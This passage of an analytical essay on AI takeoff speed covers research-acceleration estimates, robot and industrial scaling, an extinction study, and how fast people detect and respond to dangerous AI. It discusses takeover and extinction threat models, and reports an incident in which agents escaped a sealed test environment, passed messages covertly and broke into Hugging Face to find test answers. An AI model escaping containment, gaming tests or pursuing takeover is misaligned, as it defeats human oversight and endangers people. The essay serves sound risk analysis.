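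According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI expects hard-to-automate tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' time, and a shortage of compute to matter more as other obstacles shrink. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

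This part of the objection is weaker after human-level AI arrives. Once AI can do everything a researcher does, research no longer has to wait for humans. Amdahl's law therefore slows the approach to full automation more than the period after it, unless people stay involved to check the work.

Experiments are harder to get around because, as Aschenbrenner concedes, automated researchers get no extra chips to run them on. How much that matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe this with a formula in which L is research labour and C is compute, each measured relative to its starting level:

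**pace = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

Here ρ is zero or negative, and the lower it is, the less easily labour and compute can replace each other. If compute stays fixed and labour becomes unlimited, research can speed up by at most a factor of 2^(−1/ρ). This limit is 2 when ρ is −1, nearly 6 when it is −0.4, and 32 when it is −0.2. At exactly zero there is no limit, though a hundred times as much labour still makes research only ten times as fast. Aschenbrenner's tenfold speedup needs a ρ above about −0.3, and AI 2027's final multiplier of 2,000 needs one above −0.1. These figures assume that labour and compute have equal weight, but the possible speedup depends heavily on ρ, which nobody has measured for automated AI research.

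One reply is that economists have estimated ρ mostly from industries such as manufacturing. A factory can't easily rearrange its machines to suit a much larger workforce, but AI researchers can switch to methods that need fewer chips. Aschenbrenner's points that AI could choose its experiments better and that more efficient software lets each experiment use less compute also matter. AI that chose experiments three times as well would triple every ceiling above.

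Whether an r above 1 is enough for progress to accelerate depends largely on that last reply. Suppose that labour and compute contribute equally and ρ is zero. If a doubling of software doubles only the labour, total research effort rises by just 41%, and r has to exceed 2 before progress accelerates. If it also halves the compute each experiment needs, effort doubles and r only has to exceed 1. But some questions can be answered only with experiments as large as the newest model, and these won't need less compute if companies keep making the newest model bigger. Davidson's middle value of 1.2 is only slightly above 1, so progress might not accelerate if many important experiments are of this kind.

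### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of compute and algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents and internal staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of a roughly 100-page report.

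The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Much of the case for this figure depends on models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three stronger internal models between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts the estimate at about 1.7 without the newest internal models. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out the explanation that ability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise grew at the old rate. Someone looking only at released models could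 argue for that explanation.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that some of METR's team disagreed, but most accepted the doubling.

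METR attributed about 80% of the current speedup to AI, according to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode published by 80,000 Hours. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't easily explain why it lasted. The acceleration also began around when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, which fits AI being the cause. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the slope changed. The 80% figure is therefore the least well supported of the main numbers, and most of the reasoning for it is secret.

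METR's index also rises when companies train on more chips, so the doubling METR reports isn't a research multiplier as this debate uses the term. If growth in chips normally supplies half of all progress, as AI 2027 assumes, and continues at its usual pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Counting only the 80% of the speedup that METR attributes to AI lowers this to about 2.6. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to algorithmic speedups between 1.6 and 5. These conversions aren't METR's, and they would be too high if Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips for experiments.

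A figure near 3 would exceed the ceiling of 2 implied by a ρ of −1, so it is some evidence against the strongest version of the compute objection, but it doesn't help decide between a ceiling of 6 and no ceiling. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments, and saw no sign of a serious one in the next twelve months. It wasn't confident in this, because its view had changed several times as it got more information.

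Researchers' own estimates are much larger. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers very little weight, because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to a company-wide speedup. By Amdahl's law, a 12-fold gain on 55% of the work and none on the rest would roughly double total output. METR's May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report had already criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

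Controlled experiments probably underestimate the speedup. METR's February 2026 study of software developers was missing many of the tasks on which AI helps most and probably many of its keenest users. In a July note, METR's Thomas Kwa instead estimated the speedup from code output. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, and he argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone more than double what each researcher can do.

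Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed a majority of what METR found most informative. METR could still publish its top-level conclusions and disclose that it had relied on hidden evidence, but it concedes that the public has to trust its judgment more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing what drives the speedup would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the danger. His argument is plausible, but it implies that the best evidence will tend to stay secret for as long as it is useful.

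Mother Jones also questions METR's independence. Companies decide how much access METR gets, and Anthropic offered one co-author a job during the project, which the co-author declined. METR takes no money from AI companies, and it has since tightened its rules so that anyone who receives a similar offer must withdraw.

### How far the 2026 figures conflict

Anthropic's public estimates were lower than METR's. It estimated the speedup at below 2 in its August risk report and at 1.5 or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as Mowshowitz notes. It did not find a sustained doubling, its warning threshold, in either case. The company plans much stronger security and monitoring for when AI lets it make two years of progress in one.

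Anthropic and METR mostly disagreed about which side of a threshold a rough estimate fell on. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the August report with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic later said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, partly because of what it expected from its next models.

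The philosopher Toby Ord raises a more substantial objection, which Rodriguez summarises. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-time jump. Allowing for the jump, Ord gets a speedup of about 1.4. The estimate also depends on when the change is assumed to have begun. When Anthropic analysed Mythos Preview in the spring, it found a speedup of 1.86 if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it began one model later. METR reran its analysis with other methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and nearly every version gave about 2. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part it could publish. This may well be true, but nobody outside METR can use the unpublished evidence to settle the dispute.

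According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's November figures show its models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the capabilities index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for leading models since late 2024. That is a speedup of about 1.17, compared with 1.9 at Anthropic.

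The two companies' figures have different baselines. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, which may have been unusually slow, while OpenAI's comparison is with the whole frontier. Anthropic's speedup looks smaller when measured against other companies' models, so some of it could be Anthropic catching up. Both figures could be right if AI is speeding up research modestly everywhere and Anthropic has also gained from other sources, or if Anthropic uses AI better.

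OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the answers suggest a modest speedup. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as a full team without them, the agents are equivalent to a 1.67-fold increase in headcount. If labour and compute contribute equally and ρ is zero, that makes research about 1.3 times as fast. The answer about compute gives 1.2. Both figures are weak evidence because they come from hypothetical questions, but they are close to the 1.17 from the index.

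| Estimate | Pace of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's index against Epoch AI's trend | 1.17 (calculated) |
| Ord's reading of Anthropic's scores | 1.4 |
| Anthropic, September | 1.5 or more |
| Anthropic, August | Below 2 in public, just below 2 in private |
| METR, from the index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

Cunningham and colleagues don't contradict any of these. They asked whether each improvement leads to a larger one, while the table shows only how fast progress is now. A company can double its pace by giving every researcher a good assistant, then stay at that pace if the next assistant adds little. They also published before METR had seen the autumn's internal models, and they thought the feedback loops were strengthening. A doubling that lasts would be evidence for Davidson's gradual model, in which the speedup builds up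 well before AI can do everything.

### From a doubling to a runaway

Cotra drew a more alarming conclusion from her METR colleagues' report. She thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mother Jones quotes her as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

Rodriguez gives an example of such an extrapolation. Two years of progress took one year, so the next two years' worth might take six months, then three months, then six weeks. However many steps follow that first year, they take less than twelve months in total, so this rule puts unlimited progress within a year of October 2026. Limits on algorithms and chips rule out unlimited progress, but superintelligence might need only a few of the steps.

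The date depends heavily on the first speedup. The table applies the same rule to three of the estimates above. Under this rule, the time needed for each successive two years' worth of progress shrinks by a constant factor.

| Speedup so far | Time for the first two years' worth | Time for everything after it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (METR) | 12 months | 1 year |
| 1.4 (Ord) | 17 months | 3½ years |
| 1.17 (OpenAI) | 20 months | 10 years |

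The rule also makes a large assumption, that a single change of pace shows a steady trend. If progress stayed at twice its old speed, ten years of progress at the old speed would take five years. METR saw some signs that certain growth rates had recently risen again, which would favour continued acceleration, but those signs cover months at most. Cotra acknowledges some of this with the word "naively".

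Several people who know the field well shifted their views towards hers. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong, and that the report made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. Shlegeris put the chance that companies build superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Mowshowitz thought the shift was in the right direction but had already expected most of it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, when it is only a realistic possibility. He puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of that year at somewhat under 50%.

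The writer Ramez Naam thinks the alarm comes from looking at the wrong data. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on benchmarks with records of what AI does inside OpenAI and Google. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real research is messier. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's measurements would predict. METR shares part of this worry, since its index also favours tasks that are easy to check. But METR also lists the possibility that the index understates real effects, as it sometimes has. Anthropic's scores in mathematics, for example, haven't risen much faster even as AI has started to solve famous open problems.

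According to OpenAI's records, its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Part of the rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The researchers still credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, although some who work on the early stage of training said they had developed ideas for the newer model together with an agent. One said he was better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

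Judgment about which experiments to run matters more to the length of the interval than coding speed does. AI 2027's largest multipliers come from AI that chooses experiments better than any person, an ability that faster coding doesn't demonstrate. If AI stays weaker than people at choosing what to try, human decisions will keep limiting the pace of research, and the early doubling could level off for years. If AI soon overtakes people at this, the 2026 measurements will have been taken just before the period forecasters care about and will be of little use for predicting its speed.

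Cotra agrees with her critics that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. One sceptic wrote that METR's report "is missing too much", and the redactions make that hard to dispute. Cotra also expects the AI systems that emerge from the feedback loop to develop new weapons very quickly and overpower humanity easily. METR's measurements don't test that prediction, because a company's benchmark scores don't show how long it takes to build a weapon.

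## How fast factories, robots and weapons can be built

Any AI runs on chips in buildings that need electricity, cooling and repairs, and people do most of that work. To survive without people, an AI would need power plants, mines, chip factories and many robots. It might not need any of these to stop people from resisting, if it could break into their computers, win some of them over or take control of weapons that armies already own.

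Assumptions about how fast an AI could build factories, robots and weapons account for much of the difference between scenarios that last days and scenarios that last years, because an AI that means to kill people has to replace their labour first. It could replace and kill them within days only with something like Yudkowsky's self-copying machines, made in existing laboratories.

### Surviving without people

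In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone in which a population of AI systems could survive and keep growing if every human died. The systems would have to run the power plants, repair whatever broke, and eventually mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make new chips. She thought this was plausible within five to ten years.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robots and self-driving cars, debated when AI would stop needing humans. Cotra thought this was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median was fifty years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

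These dates count from the day of the debate, not from the arrival of human-level AI. According to the summary of the interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, Cotra expects AI that beats the best experts at any remote job in the early 2030s, and thinks such systems could run chip factories, repairs and the supply of raw materials without human labour one or two years later. Lee gives no figure for this gap, but if AI were intelligent enough ten years after the debate, his median would leave about forty more years.

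Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra suspects the software that controls them, in which case better AI would make existing designs useful almost at once. Lee thinks robot hands are far behind human ones and that the machines wear out too quickly. A person can work for decades, whereas a prototype might run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. He expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a robot with all the abilities of a human body to a hundred million or a billion affordable ones.

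Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her profit argument is convincing for chip factories, which can't expand fast enough to meet demand. It is weaker for their many small suppliers, and for those she relies on general-purpose robots.

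An AI might be able to take over while it still depends on some human workers. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI could get by with helpers it had coerced or persuaded. Lee doubts it would fall that far, since a mine in Chile needs people on site for the jobs its robots can't do. But he accepts that an AI could in theory run a society by giving orders through earpieces to people wearing cameras, a decade or longer before robots could replace those people at a reasonable cost. He hopes nobody would put up with this. If people did, they would be disempowered at least a decade before the AI could kill them without losing labor it needed.

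### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether an AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether one would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, says in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that no scenario could be shown to threaten extinction, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tested this hypothesis against nuclear war, disease and climate change.

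They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's nuclear weapons, which number more than 12,000. Disease was a plausible threat, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach every one of them. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the planet. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

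The team found four things an AI would need: the goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without human support. Vermeer gives no length of time, and says only that the AI must stay hidden "long enough for it to succeed".

The resources he lists allow a rough estimate. The greenhouse gases would weigh less than the plastic the world makes in a year, so an industry as large as the plastics industry could produce them within a year. One a tenth of that size could need up to a decade, and it would have to escape international monitoring throughout. The AI would also have to keep working after society began to collapse, so it would need its own power, repairs and robots before it started. RAND's end point therefore includes a slow physical build-up that a takeover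 alone might avoid. The team studied only known dangers, so its results can't rule out a faster method that an AI might invent.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the killing wouldn't have to be quick. An AI that had taken permanent control would be in "no hurry" and could use people to do the work. The objection is sound, so the obstacles RAND found could delay extinction by decades without delaying the permanent loss of human control.

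### How fast a robot economy could double

An AI that needs an industrial base can build one faster if its factories make the parts for more factories. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, written for Forethought, divide this process into three stages:

1. **AI directs human workers.** People follow expert instructions from AI, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
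2. **Robots replace human workers.** With present-day technology, robots and the factories that make them could double in number about once a year.
3. **Very small machines build things from molecules.** These could eventually double in days or weeks.

The doubling time would also shorten, because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

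One reader of the essay on LessWrong relayed a complaint that its estimate for AI-directed workers assumes too small a gap between average workers and the best ones, so the gain could be much larger. Another objected to treating the growth rate of living things as an upper limit on how fast machines could copy themselves, since evolution did not select for the fastest possible rate. Davidson and MacAskill later discussed, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the argument that the economy could double every week and the limits on natural resources that might prevent it.

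AI 2027 supports similar speeds by noting that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year and that some insects double their numbers in weeks. Neither comparison is strong evidence. A car factory buys its steel, electronics and electricity from other industries, which would also have to grow. Insects find their materials ready-made in their food, whereas a robot economy would have to mine and refine ore.

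*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates how fast the economy, including suppliers, could grow if machines did all the work and every industry put its output back into expansion. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, used a method worked out by the mathematician John von Neumann. He applied it to US government tables from 2017 that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and to records of each industry's equipment. He assumed no new technology beyond the AI and robots that replace workers.

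His technical post, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the obstacles one at a time. The doubling times in the table are 0.69 divided by the post's annual growth rates.

| Obstacles included so far | Factories staffed day and night, with stops for maintenance | Factories that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| None; labour is free | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and chips cost money | 11 months | 7 months |
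| Mining gets harder and fossil fuels run down | 12 months | 7 months |
| Factories and machines take time to build and install | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder expects a real robot economy to fall between the two columns. Adding an average two-year wait for each new building, with other delays left out, lengthens the doubling time only from about ten and a half months to seventeen. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, the economy still doubles in a year and a half at the slower pace of work.

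These are maximum rates for an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. In the fastest-growing version, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% in the United States today. Binder estimates that, starting from the present economy, total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot output would reach tens of millions within a few years. If the AI had already killed or dispossessed most of the people competing with it for electricity, it could use their supply.

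Binder's annual doubling agrees with the Forethought estimate, which is encouraging, but the two teams aren't fully independent. Karnofsky started the project that led to Binder's work, and Davidson commented on it. Someone who shared Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum made the more basic criticism that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder partly concedes this, writing that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

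His calculation also shows that an economy could grow enormously while still depending on people. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he says, production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of workers, because people whose tasks were automated could move to the remaining ones. An AI that killed people while it still depended on them would stop its own factories.

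### From thousands of robots to billions

How long replacing the workforce would take depends on the starting number, the target and the doubling time. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They note that billions of people do physical work. Suppose that the target is 3 billion robots, one for each of these workers:

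**doublings = log₂(3,000,000,000 ÷ 16,000) ≈ 17.5**

The table adds a smaller target of 30 million robots, in line with Cotra's guess that AI depends on tens of millions of people. It also adds a later start, with 10 million robots.

| Robots at the start | Robots needed | Doublings | Doubling time of one year | Doubling time of three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 3 billion | 17.5 | 17.5 years | 4.4 years |
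| 16,000 | 30 million | 10.9 | 10.9 years | 2.7 years |
| 10 million | 3 billion | 8.2 | 8.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 million | 30 million | 1.6 | 1.6 years | 5 months |

A robot that worked almost every hour of the year would do the work of about four people, so the longer rows would need two fewer doublings. At that rate, 10 million robots could already match 30 million workers.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up, which would shorten the times in the one-year column. Starting at one doubling a year, the 17.5 doublings would take about nine years if the growth rate doubled after every five doublings. If it doubled after every one, they would take just over two years, even if no doubling took less than a week. The first few doublings take up most of that time, so a small improvement in the speed of the earliest robot factories matters more than whether later ones copy themselves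 in weeks or days.

Current production gives some idea of those early doublings. Humanoid output has recently doubled every six months, but Denain and Rivière warn against extending the trend because most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West. The present supply of reducers, the precision gears that turn a motor's speed into force, is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if robots use all of it.

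Denain and Rivière also looked at how industries responded to sudden demand. American fighter production grew by a quarter each year before the Second World War effort, then nearly tripled each year. Synthetic rubber production took four years to grow from almost nothing, despite heavy government spending. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, they think factories could plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

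In AI 2027, factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. A superintelligence does in one year what Denain and Rivière's Epoch report describes as difficult for people to do in three. Both could be right, because the report assumes ordinary human engineers and managers and leaves out robots that build robots. But even a superintelligence would have to wait for factories to be built, and AI 2027 requires shortening that wait by more than any of the wartime examples did.

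Weapons could be built much sooner than robots that replace workers. The world already makes about 16 million drones a year, mostly for civilian use, and Ukraine's manufacturers began increasing their output in small workshops rather than purpose-built factories. Denain and Rivière think production could reach 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 after a surge in demand. An AI that could command these drones might defeat people years before it could do their jobs. Industrial growth would also widen one country's lead over another. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. This gives a physical basis to the race between states that Aschenbrenner describes, but only once the factories exist.

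### Knowledge that needs physical tests

These calculations all concern machines that people already know how to build. A takeover that lasts days usually needs new technology. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) that physical testing would prevent that technology from arriving so quickly. Luuk counts a takeover as fast if it takes between minutes and a couple of weeks. For a fast takeover, a superintelligence must already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, then turn it into control just as quickly.

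Luuk simulated a researcher who repeatedly chooses an idea and tests it. A more intelligent researcher chooses useful ideas more often, but each test takes the same time whoever runs it. If one researcher deliberately picks the best available idea 90% of the time and another only 10%, and both guess otherwise, the first can make progress at most nine times as fast. In the simulation with slow physical tests, the first was 8.9 times as fast. Even a perfect researcher needed about nine times as long as a single test takes to learn everything the simulation allowed, or about nine months if each test took a month.

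The delay in Luuk's simulation follows from the assumption that intelligence can't shorten a test. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that assumption, arguing that a clever AI would find quicker experiments or run many at once. But tests can run at the same time only if none needs another's result, so the time needed to invent a weapon or a self-copying machine depends on the longest chain of tests in which each needs the result of the one before. Nobody knows how long that chain is for machines that don't exist yet, so the simulation shows how a fast takeover could fail but can't establish that it would.

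Luuk allows two exceptions, both describing takeovers in which the AI disables opposition without building anything. The AI may find an existing dangerous system protected only by a weak permission check, or it may be able to win entirely through software, where tests take seconds. In the digital simulation, a superintelligence was 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary researcher, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps required slow authorisation.

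### Adoption over decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even existing machines will spread quickly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. According to a summary for an AI policy course at Aalborg University, they expect the effects to unfold gradually over decades and think existing institutions are enough to keep people in control. They distinguish inventing AI methods from turning them into products, which is slower, and from changing how businesses operate, which is slower still.

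For that reason, better models don't by themselves refute their view. In a guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they found it strange that interest in the essay surged after the disappointing release of GPT-5 in 2025, since their argument had never depended on weak models. The rapid progress of 2026 is likewise only indirect evidence against them, and faster adoption in factories, hospitals and government offices would be stronger.

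AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that arguments about what it can't do will be irrelevant. But fast AI research can't establish that superintelligence could overcome slow construction, regulation and physical testing, as this reply requires. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates the two issues. Sceptics who expect delays in both AI research and automating the economy predict a takeoff lasting decades, and AI 2027 disputes the research delay.

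In his reply, Binder says he thinks AI workers would spread through the economy more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like a new kind of machine, because businesses could give them tasks without reorganising first. He estimates that a $30,000 robot working day and night in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, which would give investors a strong incentive to move quickly. He calls a few years of delay a rounding error when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for predicting the date of an industrial explosion, but a few years could be most of the time between human-level AI and human disempowerment.

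The history of physical machines supports Narayanan and Kapoor more than the history of software does. Binder notes that people took up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks heard a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich, and Lee expects the driverless-taxi company Waymo to need years more before most taxis are driverless. Lee wrote six years ago that small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The technology worked, but the robots still haven't spread that widely. If general-purpose robots spread as slowly as self-driving cars and AI software as quickly as chatbots, people could lose control of their companies and governments decades before AI could do without their labour.

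## How fast people notice, decide and act

Slow research or slow factories would give people time, but that time would help only if they noticed the danger, decided to intervene and acted effectively before the point of no return.

The scenarios disagree about which step fails.

| Scenario | Step that fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Gwern | Noticing, then deciding | Nobody watches the overnight run, and the managers who get the warning lack authority |
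| Yudkowsky and Soares | Noticing | The AI hides its aims until it is nearly sure of winning |
| Karnofsky, Cotra | Deciding | Companies see some warning signs but keep using a profitable system |
| Aschenbrenner | Deciding | No country will risk its lead |
| AI 2027, race ending | Deciding | A committee sees the evidence and votes to continue |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Acting | Anyone who holds back alone loses out to those who don't |
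| Christiano | Acting | People can't tell who is causing the trouble, and they depend on the systems they would switch off |

A scenario in which nobody notices the danger needs no assumptions about politics. The other scenarios have to explain why people who see the danger let it continue, and most cite some form of competition. Several incidents in 2026 are a rough test of how fast people notice, decide and act, though none came close to a takeover.

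### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. Agents running on those models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, apparently to find the answers to the tests. Christiano later used the attack as his main model for a takeover. OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates to time each step of the response.

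| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking test but advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, staff take the compromised software offline and close the routes they know about |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
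| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by another route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model that did most of the damage |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family |

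OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to trace it to its own agents, but its staff had seen much of what they needed weeks earlier. On 27 June they understood that the agents were using an internal service to send messages and move around the network, but they made the wrong decision about it. The significance of the messages did not reach the leaders responsible for security incidents, who could have ordered a halt. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

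On 5 and 6 July, staff closed the routes the agents had used and restarted the tests. The repairs lasted only two days before the agents found another route.

OpenAI then identified the cause partly by luck. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation two days later was about agents attacking its own systems, and nobody yet had reason to connect it to the Hugging Face incident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

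Once OpenAI knew, it moved faster, taking five days to stop work on the main model and nine to find the last related version. Counting from late May, when a team first saw the behaviour, the company took about 60 days to notice, decide and act. In AI 2027, nine months pass between automated coding and the point of no return, which is enough time for four responses of that length, but Gwern's entire story takes one month.

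There is little independent evidence about the slowest part of the response. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore starts after staff had decided to let the tests continue, and most information about that decision comes from OpenAI.

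A response to a hostile AI could be slower or faster than this. OpenAI attributes the attack to agents trying to pass their tests. An AI plotting against its developer would take more care to avoid raising alerts, and staff might never get the equivalent of the 27 June warning. But OpenAI had run the tests without the automatic reviewer that checks what agents do in its commercial products. It later applied the reviewer to some of the recorded activity and found that it would have flagged many dangerous actions. If the reviewer worked as well in real time, it could cut the time to notice from weeks to minutes. Someone would still have to decide to stop a valuable experiment, which was the step that failed on 27 June.

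### Twelve weeks before the government knew

Governments can respond only to incidents they know about. On 18 June 2026 an AI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days later. The two dates don't show how much of that delay came before anyone discovered the access and how much came after.

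The 84-day delay would matter far more if AI were already doing the research. In September 2027, the company in *AI 2027* makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. At that pace, it would make twelve years of progress in 84 days, before allowing for diminishing returns. A delay starting on 18 September 2027 would end on 11 December. By then, in the story, the safety team has raised the alarm, the committee has voted and Agent-5 is becoming superintelligent.

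Twelve years is too high an estimate, partly because of diminishing returns. In an example from AI 2027, human researchers would hit the limits of their methods after five to ten more years. Automated researchers working 50 times as fast would hit them after 37 to 73 days, so progress would stall before the 84 days were over. Algorithms also account for only about half of AI progress, so twelve years of algorithmic progress would amount to about six years of overall progress.

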